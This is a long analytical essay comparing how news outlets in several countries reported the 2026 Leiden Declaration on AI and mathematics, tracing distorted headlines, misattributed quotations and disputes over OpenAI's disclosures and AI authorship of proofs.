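The technology site Futurism used the phrase more harshly. Victor Tangermann's *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Not to “Believe the Hype” About AI* calls the Declaration "perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet". The article must date from between 2 and 30 June, because Tangermann places OpenAI's announcement in the previous month and quotes Sloman's interview with Ochigame. It probably appeared in the first few days, since it gives a figure of 150 and the number of signatures soon rose into the thousands.

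The headline is in some ways better than AFP's. It makes clear that the warning is for governments, and "about AI" is closer than "maths abilities" to the Declaration's general point about the industry's products. However, it presents one of the text's 23 recommendations as the common message of everyone who signed. Some may have signed mainly because of the advice on attribution or training data.

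In the article itself, Tangermann narrows the warning to AI's ability "to solve complex mathematical problems" and writes that the signatories were "throwing cold water on claims of a revolution in the field". The opening makes this sound like a dispute over whether the results are real. Tangermann starts with a 23-year-old without formal mathematical training who claimed to have solved an Erdős problem using ChatGPT, moves on to OpenAI's claim about the unit distance conjecture, and then presents the Declaration as the rebuke.

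But the results at the start of the article were sound. Shortly before the Declaration appeared, Physics World had reported that a language model found a correct proof of Erdős problem 1196 that was less than a page long and used an approach human mathematicians had not taken. Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. The Declaration does not dispute any of these results, though experts could reasonably disagree about how much they matter.

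Tangermann also makes the mood darker by shortening a quotation from Ulrike Tillmann of the IMU. In a single sentence, Tillmann welcomed the opportunities AI creates and warned that it raises questions mathematicians have to examine. AFP quotes both halves, but Tangermann quotes only the half about questions, which makes Tillmann sound like one more critic.

Tangermann also stretches what the working group says about money, writing that the difficulty of finding funding often forces academics "to endorse the tech at all costs". The working group describes a temptation but doesn't say that anyone has to endorse AI. It observes that industry has offered jobs, money and computing resources that "some mathematicians have found attractive", at a time when universities are short of funds.

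Tangermann also attributes a warning about "plausible but unreliable" arguments to Leslie Ann Goldberg, the head of computer science at Oxford, although the sentence appears word for word in the Declaration. Goldberg may have been quoting it, but the article makes it look as though a supporter had independently reached the same conclusion.

Tangermann still reports the recommendation more fully than AFP does. The article quotes the advice to consult experts and reports the call for regulation, along with the working group's reasons, which include military use, misinformation and environmental costs. It also mentions the use of research as training data without the authors' consent. But readers reach the advice only after Tangermann has explained it as a judgement on AI's ability to solve problems.

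Leiden University's list of coverage also includes Futurism's headline, in a version on the news portal MSN. The selection of articles on the Declaration's own website includes the reports in *The New York Times*, *Scientific American* and *Science*, but not those from Futurism or AFP.

### Three rewrites

CW Pakistan's *Over 150 Mathematicians Sign Leiden Declaration Warning Against AI Hype* (2026), published on 4 June, opens by paraphrasing AFP almost point by point. The technology site reports that the signatories urged governments not to accept claims about AI's mathematical capabilities "at face value". Like AFP, it narrows the subject to mathematics. But "at face value" improves on "don't believe" because it implies that governments should check a claim before accepting it, which is roughly what the working group recommends.

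Mind Matters' *A moment of sanity* uses AFP's story for a different purpose. The site asks readers to support a centre that promotes "human exceptionalism". The article starts by mocking well-known people who have treated chatbots as conscious or human, then quotes AFP's story from Phys.org but cuts Tillmann's remark about exciting opportunities. It concludes that the mathematicians had noticed that people who don't understand a field "will believe that AI has done something it hasn't".

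The working group would probably agree that outsiders have trouble judging results in mathematics, since that is why it wants officials to ask experts. It does not deny that AI's reported achievements happened, and it does not address whether machines are conscious. Mind Matters used a text about research practice in an argument about human uniqueness.

The furthest departure is on Feedbagel, which summarises articles from other sites. Its summary of Futurism's report, *Over 150 Mathematicians Warn Governments Against Believing AI Hype in Mathematics*, still carries Tangermann's name. According to the summary, the mathematicians argue that the claims about Erdős problems are exaggerated and that AI models "are not truly solving problems autonomously" in the way the public might believe.

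The Declaration contains no such argument. Futurism's article does not attribute one to the signatories either, although a summariser could easily infer it from "rebuke" and "cold water". The argument slightly resembles the working group's statement that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result", but that statement is about who deserves credit. A model can solve a problem without human help and still depend on ideas it learned from other people's papers, so the working group can make this point without denying that the model solved the problem.

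Some of the drift came from readers rather than editors. Under highplainsdem's post on Democratic Underground, which quotes *The New York Times* and not AFP, one reader replied, "LLMs are bad at math... don't trust them." The reader did not get this idea from the quoted extracts, which mention successful AI results in research-level mathematics. People who already thought that language models could not do mathematics were likely to think the slogan confirmed it.

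### The case for AFP's headline

AFP still had good grounds for its headline, since the working group is sceptical of claims about AI. It says the industry has a strong incentive to overstate what its products can do, thinks publicity for AI results is often misleading, and lists unreliable proofs as the first threat to mathematics.

The authors' press release had already shifted the emphasis from how much AI tools matter to what they can do before AFP wrote its headline. It calls one of the five threats "Overhyping of results" and says that announcements without scientific scrutiny lead to "overestimation of AI capabilities". The Declaration's own wording is "overemphasizing the significance of automated tools". Oxford Mathematics (2026), the news page of the mathematics institute at Ursula Martin's university, made the same shift on the day of release when it listed "misleading hype and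 overestimation of AI capabilities" among the threats.

Harris also used the slogan broadly, telling Roberts in their interview that corporations artificially generate much of the excitement about AI and that the Declaration warns against this with the words "Don't believe the hype". Harris wanted mathematicians to have "the last word" on what is mathematically exciting. That concerns who should judge the importance of a result, and has little to do with how a government should take advice.

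In Silicon Reckoner, Harris, one of the Declaration's authors, objects at length to journalists who described him and his coauthors as frightened. He doesn't object to the reports that used the "hype" phrase, which he describes as conveying a concern that AI models may be less reliable than the industry claims. He suggests that the Declaration's most consequential effect could be to give investors another reason to be nervous. If he was content with that reading, AFP does not deserve all the blame for it.

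Jim Portegies told Cursor that companies exaggerate when they suggest that a model that can solve mathematical problems can solve everything, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore just around the corner. He called it "incredibly interesting" that AI can solve more and more mathematical problems. But while he thinks AI is very good at applying ideas from one area of mathematics to another, he considers it much weaker at developing new theories, and weaker still outside mathematics.

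In an interview with the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, which Harris translates in Silicon Reckoner, Portegies said that as AI improves in mathematics, "its general reasoning skills also improve". The Declaration is more guarded and calls this transfer an assumption. Portegies can accept some transfer and still object to the companies' claim, because getting better at reasoning falls far short of being able to solve everything.

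His assessment of AI's weaknesses could soon be out of date. On 1 August, OpenAI announced ten further advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Anyone who had taken AFP's headline to mean that AI could not do mathematics would have struggled to explain them. Portegies's objection to generalising from mathematics to everything else applies even if such results are correct, as does the advice to ask an expert what they mean.

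## Ars Technica, The Next Web and Gizmodo on technology companies in mathematics

AFP's story left readers wondering how good AI is at mathematics. Ars Technica and The Next Web focused on the companies that make AI and mentioned them in their headlines. Gizmodo, another technology site, found someone who criticized the companies and had played no part in writing the Declaration.

Leiden University's list of coverage gives Ars Technica's headline as "Mathematicians warn of AI threats to profession as industry encroaches". "Encroaches" is a strong word, but it fits the working group's fear that companies will pull research towards whatever they can automate. "Profession" is less exact, because the working group writes about threats to the values of mathematical research, and a reader could take the headline to be about jobs. The group's concerns do extend to careers, though, since it expects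 students and early-career mathematicians to suffer most.

In a statement for the press release, Kevin Buzzard remarked on the companies' sudden interest in mathematics. Jim Portegies gave a reason for it in the *NRC* interview that Harris translated in Silicon Reckoner. He called solving a mathematical problem "clever marketing" and said of the companies that "their actual goal is not to further mathematics". He thinks they want material for training AI.

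OpenAI's announcement of the unit distance result gives this some support. Near the end, the company writes that "the takeaway is bigger than this particular result" and looks forward to uses in biology, engineering and medicine, and to automating research itself. But a company can have these aims and still care about the theorem, and OpenAI also presents the proof as a contribution to geometry.

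### What OpenAI disclosed

Rodrigo Ochigame complained in *The New York Times* that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its methods, prompts, training data or computing resources. Ochigame calls these "basic information needed to assess the scientific meaning of the result", in a passage quoted in the personal blog post *Mathematics, A.I., and the Leiden Declaration Part 2* (Simanaitis, 2026).

Ochigame is right that OpenAI's announcement did not describe the prompts or the training data, but the rest of the complaint is too sweeping. OpenAI published an abridged version of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also said that the model was general-purpose, had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem, and had no extra software to guide its search for a proof. After checking the proof, the company tested how often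 its models could solve the problem with different amounts of computing, and published the results in a chart.

Outsiders have no good way to check the statements about method. Without the prompts, for example, they cannot tell how much the wording of the question helped. The chart also covers only one problem. OpenAI had tried the model on "a collection of Erdős problems" but did not say how many, so Ursula Martin's objection that nobody hears about the failures still applied.

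Ochigame was also suspicious of the timing, telling Roberts it was "perhaps not a coincidence" that the announcement came on the day news broke that OpenAI was preparing to list its shares. But Harris says it was a coincidence that the Declaration came out thirteen days after OpenAI's proof, and it seems fair to allow that the company's timing may have been one too.

OpenAI disclosed more with each later release. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published on 1 August, put the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. OpenAI also supplied a computer-checkable version of each argument and the model's account of its reasoning. Senén Barro Ameneiro, who directs an AI research centre at the University of Santiago de Compostela, criticised the cost figure in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems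 using its Astra*. He compared OpenAI to a lottery winner who mentions the price of the winning ticket but not of the others. He also knew of no published prompts. Barro says neither gap casts doubt on the proofs. Both gaps do make it harder to judge what the method would cost, or whether it would work, on somebody else's problem.

OpenAI partly answered this criticism in October, when it released hundreds of papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 open problems and that OpenAI claimed full or partial results on 372 of them. That is a success rate of about 9%, the kind of figure Martin had found missing in June. OpenAI also gave the average computing time per result, about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use. However, it provided prompts and what it called reasoning traces for only ten of the proofs. Leech and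 colleagues reject the term "reasoning traces" because these were compressed summaries of the model's attempts.

Mathematicians had meanwhile found a way to record AI failures without relying on the companies. The organisers of the First Proof project collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, and gave them to four AI systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, published in *The Washington Post*, that seven of the ten problems received at least one correct solution. Referees judged a few solutions flawless, asked for minor revisions to others and failed the rest. Ten problems is a small sample, but the organisers chose the problems themselves and published the failures along with the successes.

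OpenAI's May and August announcements give less information about training data than about any other item on Ochigame's list. The Next Web's headline is also about training data.

### The Next Web on permission

According to that headline, the world's mathematicians had told AI companies to "stop using their work without permission". The headline is right about the grievance, since the working group objects to companies training models on mathematicians' work without consent. In the *New York Times* interview, as Simanaitis quotes it, Ochigame says that most mathematicians "never imagined, much less consented" to having their work used in AI with military applications.

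But the headline is wrong about whom the working group was addressing, because the clause on consent is for mathematical organisations. The group makes a narrower request of companies. Leiden University (2026) accurately summarises it in a news report as asking that collaborations with industry meet the standards people expect of academic research.

"Without permission" also simplifies the complaint, which is partly about licences that nobody wrote with AI in mind. A mathematician who posts a paper under an open licence allows other people to reuse it, probably without having thought of language models, so companies may have had a kind of permission. Telling them to respect existing permissions would do little for that mathematician. New licences might help, which is why the clause is for the organisations that negotiate them.

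"The world's mathematicians" also overstates the support. Sixteen people wrote the declaration, and The Next Web itself reports only 37 verified signatories on the first day. Only the IMU's endorsement gives the phrase some basis.

The Next Web's article is better than its headline. It explains that the declaration does not oppose AI in mathematics, and it correctly lists the consent clause among the recommendations to organisations. It then promises recommendations "at four levels" but describes only those for individuals, organisations and policymakers, omitting industry. Readers who want to know what mathematicians told AI companies to do therefore do not learn about the standards for collaboration or the request that employees be free to discuss company policies openly.

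The Next Web also makes two minor factual mistakes. It dates the release to a Monday, although 2 June was a Tuesday, and gives the working group 17 members instead of 16. More seriously, it says the Declaration cites Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example of late publication, but the Declaration names no company. Portegies gave that example to Scientific American, so The Next Web turned one author's example into a criticism of Google by all 16 authors and, by implication, the IMU.

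### Gizmodo and Daniel Litt

The headline of Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* is more alarming than the article justifies. Gizmodo reports that the Declaration "isn't denouncing the use of AI in mathematical research" and describes it as raising the question of what responsible use would mean. This is accurate, and many readers of that day's other headlines would not have guessed it. The subheading goes too far the other way with its claim that AI is reshaping mathematics and "that's fine", whereas the working group leaves each mathematician to decide whether to use AI at all.

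Ochigame told Gizmodo that the group had agreed to publish only once it reached "full consensus", after debating every point and collecting comments from many other people. The process "tested everyone's patience". This may help to explain why the Declaration is far less harsh about the companies than Ochigame and Harris are in interviews. Its wording had to be acceptable to all 16 members, including those more comfortable with AI. A journalist who took the tone from the interviews would write a headline like The Next Web's.

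Gizmodo also asked what should happen first, a question most early coverage skipped. Ochigame thought disclosure of AI tools would be the easiest recommendation to carry out, since it mainly needs clearer instructions to authors. Mathematicians can start on this themselves. Ochigame also wanted governments to prioritize regulating the industry, because its effects reach well beyond mathematics.

Gizmodo spoke to Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who had not worked on the Declaration but was one of the experts OpenAI consulted about the unit distance proof. He said that a number of AI mathematics start-ups were rushing out results without properly checking them or putting them in context. Most of these results were correct, he said, but "also not very interesting", and the companies had financial reasons to suggest otherwise.

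The first threat listed in the Declaration is that AI produces unreliable arguments, but Litt found that most of the start-ups' results held up. His objection is closer to the fourth threat, that results get publicity before anyone has judged whether they matter. Checking a proof by computer doesn't help with that, because it can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it matters.

Litt was describing start-ups in early June, and his description doesn't fit the results OpenAI released in October. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of those results to be of the highest theoretical interest, at "Fields Medal level". Companies still have an incentive to exaggerate, but by October a company could also have important results to announce.

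Litt said the Declaration was timely and that much of it matched his own thinking. He also called AI "very important and powerful" and expected it to help with interesting mathematics, though he did not think the tools would do that on their own.

### How the companies responded

Neither The Next Web nor Gizmodo quotes anyone from an AI company. Johnson interviewed Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, for an article that mentions the Declaration, but Bubeck's comments are about the unit distance proof. He says the models are weak at understanding why they are working on a problem and "don't have broader agendas". The working group would probably agree, since it counts choosing one's own questions among the values of mathematics.

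There is no known response to the Declaration from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Harmonic, Math, Inc. or Axiom Math. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, did publish a reply to the Fields medallists' separate declaration in September. It appears in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) on Proofs and Prompts, a website about AI and mathematics. Nguyen argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and that the medallists' objections "will not age well".

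OpenAI responded briefly when it announced its ten results in August. It expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's impact on mathematics, including those who had signed the Declaration, but disagreed with them about authorship. The working group wants humans to keep both credit and responsibility. OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but declined the credit, saying that its system had generated the arguments and that claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they came about.

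OpenAI did not mention consent or training data. On access, it pointed to a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of its best ChatGPT models. This would help researchers who cannot afford the tools, but it also makes them more dependent on one company. The working group wants publicly funded computing instead. The ten results came from an internal model that those researchers could not use. OpenAI had also invited some mathematicians to its San Francisco offices in early August to discuss what AI would leave for them to do, according to a *Washington Post* article that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026).

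In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Harris calls OpenAI's position a "blatant contradiction" of the Declaration and suspects that the respect it expressed was insincere. He ran OpenAI's statement through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified the sentence on authorship as machine-written. He says in a footnote that he has no opinion on Pangram's reliability, and OpenAI published the sentence as its own view in any case. A reader replied that one can deeply respect people and still disagree with them, which seems right.

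Harris has a better argument in the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists that publishes many of the field's journals. The association requires every author to be an identifiable human who made a substantial intellectual contribution and takes full responsibility for the work. Harris concludes that OpenAI will have to name human authors if it wants to publish in those journals. But the same rules create a difficulty for his side, because a correct proof could have no eligible author. If OpenAI's staff only helped prepare the manuscripts, they may not have contributed enough to qualify, and the association treats unearned authorship as a violation. The Silicon Reckoner reader who defended OpenAI's show of respect also suggested listing the AI as a co-author while the humans answer for the whole paper, but the association would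 have to change its rules to allow this.

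## Coverage in India, the Netherlands, Italy and Croatia

Most English-language reporters relied on a few of the Declaration's authors and on press statements. Indian and Croatian outlets reworked much of the same material. Dutch newspapers had several of the authors nearby. Some Italian writers covered the subject weeks or months later, when AI companies had more results to show.

### India

*The Indian Express* published an explainer headlined "Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use", which Leiden University includes in its list of coverage. "Unchecked" fits the Declaration in two senses, since the working group wants mathematicians to check what AI produces and governments to put some checks on the industry. The word also allows for careful use of AI, unlike Scientific American's "rein in". The explainer probably appeared in the first days of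 June, given the "hundreds" in its headline, since the Declaration had more than two thousand signatories within a week.

India Today's headline, "Mathematicians raise concerns over growing use of AI in research, back new declaration", is vaguer. It emphasizes growing use, but the working group is more worried about how people use AI in research than how much they use it. Moneycontrol, a business news site, ran "Over 150 mathematicians call for caution amid soaring claims about AI breakthroughs". The number matches AFP's, but this headline is better than the agency's because it leads readers to doubt the claims and leaves open what AI can do.

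The CSR Journal, an Indian magazine on corporate social responsibility, used the same headline as India Today, so the two articles may share a source. Its article, *Mathematicians Raise Concerns Over Growing Use of AI in Research*, accepts that AI has "impressive capabilities" and focuses on verification. It omits the slogan about hype and reports the advice to policymakers as a warning against "relying exclusively" on what technology companies say. This is close to what the working group wrote and does not imply that AI is bad at mathematics.

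The magazine also explains that a wrong proof does so much harm because mathematicians build new theorems on old ones, so a false result in the literature can undermine later work that depends on it. But it mistakenly contrasts AI-generated proofs with conventional ones, "which can be carefully reviewed and independently verified by experts". Experts can review both kinds, as nine mathematicians did with OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and human proofs can also be wrong.

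The CSR Journal cites Leslie Ann Goldberg and Kevin Buzzard, mathematical scientists at British universities who both supplied statements for the press release. Like Futurism, it credits Goldberg with a sentence from the Declaration, the warning about plausible but unreliable arguments. Unless one outlet copied the other, both probably found the sentence in Goldberg's prepared statement, where Goldberg would have been quoting the Declaration.

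The magazine paraphrased Buzzard's remark about the companies' sudden interest in mathematics as evidence of "the growing importance of the discipline". Jim Portegies, however, told the Dutch newspaper *NRC* that this interest was clever marketing. Both explanations can be true, because mathematics would make poor advertising if people did not respect it.

Although The CSR Journal is a magazine about corporate responsibility, its coverage includes little about what companies should do. It reports the complaints about company blogs and missing attribution, but leaves out consent for training data, the standards for collaboration with industry and the call for regulation.

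The magazine's account also quotes no Indian researchers, although the signatories listed on the Leiden Declaration website include assistant professors Kuldeep Saha of TCG CREST, a research institute in Kolkata, and Arpan Dutta of the Indian Institute of Technology Bhubaneswar. The working group worries about researchers who cannot access AI tools, and it wants governments to pay for public computing. Someone at an Indian institute could have told readers whether access was already a problem there. Without such an interview, the account could have appeared almost unchanged in Britain or the United States.

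### The Netherlands

*De Volkskrant*'s headline translates as "Prominent mathematicians warn of dangers of AI: 'OpenAI is not at all open about what exactly they did'". The Declaration names no company, so the quote must come from a person. Rodrigo Ochigame had said much the same to *The New York Times*. "Not at all" is too harsh, given how much OpenAI published alongside the proof, but the complaint about what "exactly" it did is fairer because the company withheld its prompts.

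The *Leidsch Dagblad*, Leiden's local newspaper, also described the mathematicians as prominent, whereas AFP, Futurism and Moneycontrol reported how many there were. "Prominent" was more informative than "over 150", because the supporters included Peter Scholze and Robbert Dijkgraaf and the figure was out of date within days.

*NRC* interviewed Portegies and ran the headline "Don't let big tech decide which mathematics matters", which does not mention OpenAI. Few other headlines touch on the choice of research questions, though that concern may outlast any particular dispute about a proof. A company can influence that choice without giving orders, by offering jobs, money and computing resources to people whose problems suit its models.

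A mathematician who dislikes a national funding programme can at least argue with the committee, but the working group sees no similar way to challenge corporate decisions. This difference is one reply to the possible objection that governments have always steered mathematics through funding and that mathematicians have never had complete freedom.

*Trouw* used a more personal headline, "What is still our role?" The news site NU.nl carried the same words under a label for stories from other media, so the two entries in Leiden University's list are one report. The question expresses more anxiety than the Declaration, where the working group takes the value of human mathematicians for granted and asks them to defend it. But the quotation marks suggest that a mathematician said it. If so, Michael Harris was wrong to blame only journalists for stories about frightened mathematicians.

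Scholze had already given an answer in the press release. In the version on a University of Edinburgh page, he says that "the goal of mathematical research is human understanding of mathematics", and concludes that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. He compares mathematical ideas to children, saying that both need years of care and that he would not leave raising either to AI. Dijkgraaf's statement similarly describes "the cultivation of understanding, judgement and human insight" as the deeper purpose of mathematics.

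On this view, mathematicians would still have work to do even if a machine could prove every open conjecture, because people would not yet understand the proofs. This is a good answer to a question about purpose, but it is less reassuring about jobs. Universities and governments decide how many people to pay to understand mathematics, and they might pay fewer if machines supplied the theorems.

The *Leidsch Dagblad* raised a related problem: "What if scientific proofs surpass human beings?" A proof might be too long for anyone to check, in which case a computer can help. A proof might also be correct and checked without anyone being able to see why the result is true. Formalization does not help with that, and the working group considers showing why a result is true one of the purposes of a proof.

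The newspaper also interviewed David Holmes, one of the Declaration's authors. Leiden University quotes Holmes from the interview: "Why should students still have to learn things if ChatGPT can solve them?" Holmes was probably raising a difficulty for readers to take seriously rather than arguing against teaching mathematics, since the Declaration defends human understanding.

Teachers already know the solutions to the exercises they set, and they set them to train the student. Wang Yanhua in Shanghai, for example, has students write out calculations by hand. This reasoning may not persuade a student who only needs the result, for instance in an engineering course. The Declaration warns that students and early-career mathematicians suffer most from the changes but contains little else on teaching, which the *Leidsch Dagblad* interview covered in more depth. Still, one social media user quoted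 by Leiden University planned to devote the first week of a class to the Declaration.

### Portegies in Cursor

Portegies gave a fuller account of the Declaration to Cursor, the magazine of Eindhoven University of Technology. He said the idea began in a Cambridge pub, which places it before September 2025, at least eight months before OpenAI's unit distance result. Cursor does not mention OpenAI, so its readers would have had no reason to think the Declaration was a reply to the company.

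Cursor's opening sentence, "The rapid rise of AI is threatening mathematics", is blunter than Portegies's own comments. When the magazine asks whether AI isn't actually a blessing for mathematics, he agrees that the results are scientifically interesting and then discusses what AI does badly.

Cursor also counts the threats differently from the Declaration. It lists unreliable results, poor attribution, secrecy about methods, dependence on commercial AI and growing inequality, then adds the loss of autonomy as if it were a sixth. The Declaration counts autonomy among its five threats and includes both inequality and dependence in the threat about incentives. Cursor's list omits premature publicity, although Portegies criticises the companies' exaggerations later in the article.

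He mainly criticises companies for presenting skill at mathematics as a sign of general ability, which he says creates "misplaced confidence". Mathematics could be a special case, because a computer can check a model's formal proofs and there is no comparable way to check a legal opinion or most medical advice.

OpenAI said its model had no special training in mathematics. If that is right, Portegies cannot dismiss the unit distance proof as the product of a narrow mathematical skill. But somebody would still have to test the same model separately on law or medicine.

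Portegies said the aim was for mathematicians, governments and "commercial actors" to take action, "in solidarity with other academic disciplines and societal institutions". Portegies named companies alongside the other groups, though the Declaration has no numbered recommendations for them. Cursor's English version ends with a note that AI-assisted tools translated the article and an editor reviewed it, a disclosure similar to what the working group asks of mathematicians.

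### Italy

Some Italian mathematicians could have known about the Declaration by the morning of 3 June, when a message titled *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* went out on a mailing list at the Scuola Normale in Pisa for specialists in the calculus of variations and geometric measure theory. The message included a link but no comment.

On 12 June, Dalia (2026) offered a slogan in *AI e matematica, l'avvertimento di oltre 150 ricercatori*, on the technology site Webnews: "enthusiasm yes, but science isn't done by press release". This is better than "don't believe the hype" because it concerns how results reach the public, and even a correct result can be communicated badly. It also fits the Declaration's clause on press releases.

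The article is less accurate than its headline. Dalia writes that more than 150 researchers launched the Declaration from Leiden, but only 16 people wrote it, and by then it had more than two thousand signatures. Dalia also presents it as a request for common rules "after" announcements by companies such as OpenAI. Harris complained about other reports that made this connection.

### Il Bo Live on AI and mathematicians' jobs

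Francesco Suman wrote a more ambitious article, *L'intelligenza artificiale può rubare il lavoro ai matematici?* ("Can artificial intelligence steal mathematicians' jobs?"), for the University of Padua's magazine, Il Bo Live, on 6 July. It begins by contrasting pure mathematics with the experimental sciences, where AI can help plan an experiment or process the data but cannot yet handle a test tube. Suman thinks AI has already produced surprising results in pure mathematics because the field has no such physical obstacle.

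Suman's reason for looking at mathematics first is sensible, and it does not depend on anyone's motives. Harris instead stressed investment, and the working group stressed advertising and training data.

Suman then cites two results from 2025 as evidence. Google's Gemini Deep Think read the International Mathematical Olympiad questions in English and solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal, which about 8% of contestants receive. Aristotle, a system made by the start-up Harmonic, solved a variant of Erdős problem 124. "Variant" is a careful choice of word because a computer certifies only the statement it is given, and a variant can be easier than the original.

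Suman writes that OpenAI's system showed that Erdős's proposed solution to the unit distance problem was not the best possible. This is more accurate than Scientific American's "solved", and a reader without any mathematics can follow it.

Suman is less careful a few paragraphs later, writing that AI can solve problems better than the best mathematicians "living or dead" could, and can formulate new ones. None of the examples supports this. The Olympiad is for pupils who have not yet started university, and one important disproof does not show that mathematicians were incapable of finding what they had missed. The claim looks less extravagant after the autumn's results, but in July it went well beyond the evidence. It is also the kind of overstatement that the working group wants science journalists to avoid.

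Suman compares Lean to a proofreader who reads and understands mathematical language. The comparison conveys that Lean finds mistakes in an existing proof, but "understands" is misleading because Lean cannot check whether the definitions match what the mathematician had in mind.

Suman presents the Declaration as an attempt by mathematicians to sit down together and set rules for themselves. He correctly dates the Leiden conference to September 2025, whereas the Italian Mathematical Union gives October in *Riflessioni sull'Intelligenza Artificiale e il suo impatto sulla comunità matematica italiana* (2026).

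Suman first quotes the working group's statement that mathematicians can choose whether and how to adopt AI and are responsible for the future of their discipline. English-language headlines had mostly omitted that point, and putting it first makes the Declaration look more like a matter of professional responsibility than a protest. Suman then discusses how results are verified and quotes the warning about plausible but unreliable arguments, correctly attributing it to the Declaration.

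Suman's article, published five weeks after the Declaration, explains recent AI results and then guides readers through the document. Suman discusses whether a proof is reliable and treats Lean as a tool for finding out. Suman gives less attention to the harder question of whether a proof that nobody understands does everything a proof should do than the *Leidsch Dagblad*'s headline writer did. Il Bo Live tagged the article with topics ranging from licences and inequality to science journalism and energy consumption, but none of the tags is about hype.

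The title matches the Declaration less well. The working group is concerned about careers mainly because hiring and funding may come to favour people who use AI. It does not predict that machines will replace mathematicians.

### Scienza in rete and the argument about understanding

Giampietro (2026) begins *Intelligenza artificiale e matematica*, published by the science site Scienza in rete on 5 November, with the slogan "Solve mathematics, solve everything". The slogan sums up the inference that Portegies objected to in Cursor. Giampietro then describes mathematics as an instrument of "soft power" with which "AI capitalists" reassure investors. Harris had made much the same point about investment to AFP, in plainer language.

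Giampietro asks who can verify and understand AI's proofs. The recent results that Giampietro lists show that these are separate problems. In September, Anthropic announced that AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Specialists had understood that proof before a computer checked it. On 6 October, OpenAI posted more than seven hundred papers by an internal model, with progress on hundreds of open problems. Specialists could only start trying to understand these papers after they were posted, and there were far more than they could absorb quickly.

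Giampietro also mentions that OpenAI found "a counterexample to the Navier–Stokes equations", which describe the motion of fluids. The wording is loose, since the counterexample would be to a conjecture about the equations, that flows which start out smooth always stay smooth. Like "solved" in Scientific American, this small inaccuracy makes it harder for readers to tell what the AI did.

Giampietro wrote that thousands of researchers had signed a declaration calling for more transparency from developers about data and methods. The number is right, but the request is broader than the declaration's, because the working group's text sets standards only for companies' collaborations with mathematicians. The general demand that companies reveal their data and methods is closer to what Ochigame said in interviews. Giampietro discusses it alongside the Fields medallists' open letter of 11 September,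 and by then it may have been hard to distinguish the authors' public complaints from what all 16 had agreed to publish.

The title of Giampietro's article translates as "Be careful what you wish for: the AI oracle and the future of mathematics". Citing the logician Hykel Hosni, Giampietro writes that mathematicians from Leibniz to Hilbert looked for ways to automate calculation long before electronic computers existed. This usefully corrects accounts in which technology companies come to mathematics from outside. The working group makes a related concession in the opening line of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, writing that technological developments "have repeatedly transformed the practice of mathematics".

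The history does not settle the dispute about the companies, because a mathematician can want to automate calculation and still object to the terms on which a private firm provides the machine. Automating a calculation also differs from automating the choice of what to prove. Giampietro thinks the meaning of knowledge, the training of new generations and the independence of research are at stake, and calls mathematics the canary in the mine for other kinds of knowledge.

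### A legal comparison

In a note to clients, the law firm McDermott compares the Declaration with the European Union's AI Act and Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025. The news reports did not mention the Italian law. The Declaration is voluntary and the two laws are binding, but McDermott finds that they agree on disclosure and human responsibility. It describes the Declaration's advice to consult experts as a "plain-language gloss" on the AI Act's controls against misleading and manipulative practices.

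That last comparison is a stretch. The Act's controls on manipulation concern what an AI system does to the people exposed to it, whereas the working group is worried about what companies tell governments. The match on disclosure is also loose. McDermott cites the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content, but the working group wants authors to name the tools they used even when a human wrote every sentence, so a mathematician could comply with the law and still fall short of the Declaration.

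### Croatia

The Croatian technology site Bug.hr published Sandro Vrbanus's *Više od 150 matematičara upozorava na opasnosti preuveličavanja sposobnosti AI-ja* ("More than 150 mathematicians warn of the dangers of exaggerating AI's capabilities") on 8 June. The headline uses AFP's number, but the article follows Futurism much more closely.

Vrbanus begins, as Victor Tangermann did in Futurism, with people who had no formal mathematical training and reportedly solved Erdős problems using ChatGPT. The article then covers OpenAI's unit distance result, followed by the Declaration. Vrbanus writes that the signatories want to temper claims of a revolution in the field, while Tangermann wrote that they were "throwing cold water" on such claims. Both narrow the Declaration's warning to governments to one about AI's ability to solve complex problems.

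Vrbanus's treatment of Ulrike Tillmann, the IMU's vice president, also resembles Tangermann's. Both leave out her welcome for AI's opportunities, which The Star printed in AFP's story. Vrbanus reports only her remark about questions that need examining and her call for human judgement and transparent practices. Each similarity could be a coincidence, but together they make it likely that Vrbanus adapted Futurism's article, perhaps with some help from AFP's. If so, Tangermann's article must have appeared by 8 June.

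Vrbanus translates the slogan's "hype" as *marketinško pretjerivanje*, "marketing exaggeration", which makes clear who is exaggerating and why. This improves on the English word, which covers any kind of excited talk, including a journalist's. The Croatian is closer to the working group's explanation, which is about the industry's commercial incentive. Vrbanus also reports the advice to consult experts instead of relying on press releases.

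Elsewhere, Vrbanus's rewording made the text harsher. The working group warns of plausible but unreliable arguments, which may or may not be wrong, while Vrbanus describes arguments that are convincing but "completely incorrect". The article then discusses AI "hallucinations" contaminating peer review and links to an earlier Bug.hr article to show that the worry extends beyond mathematics.

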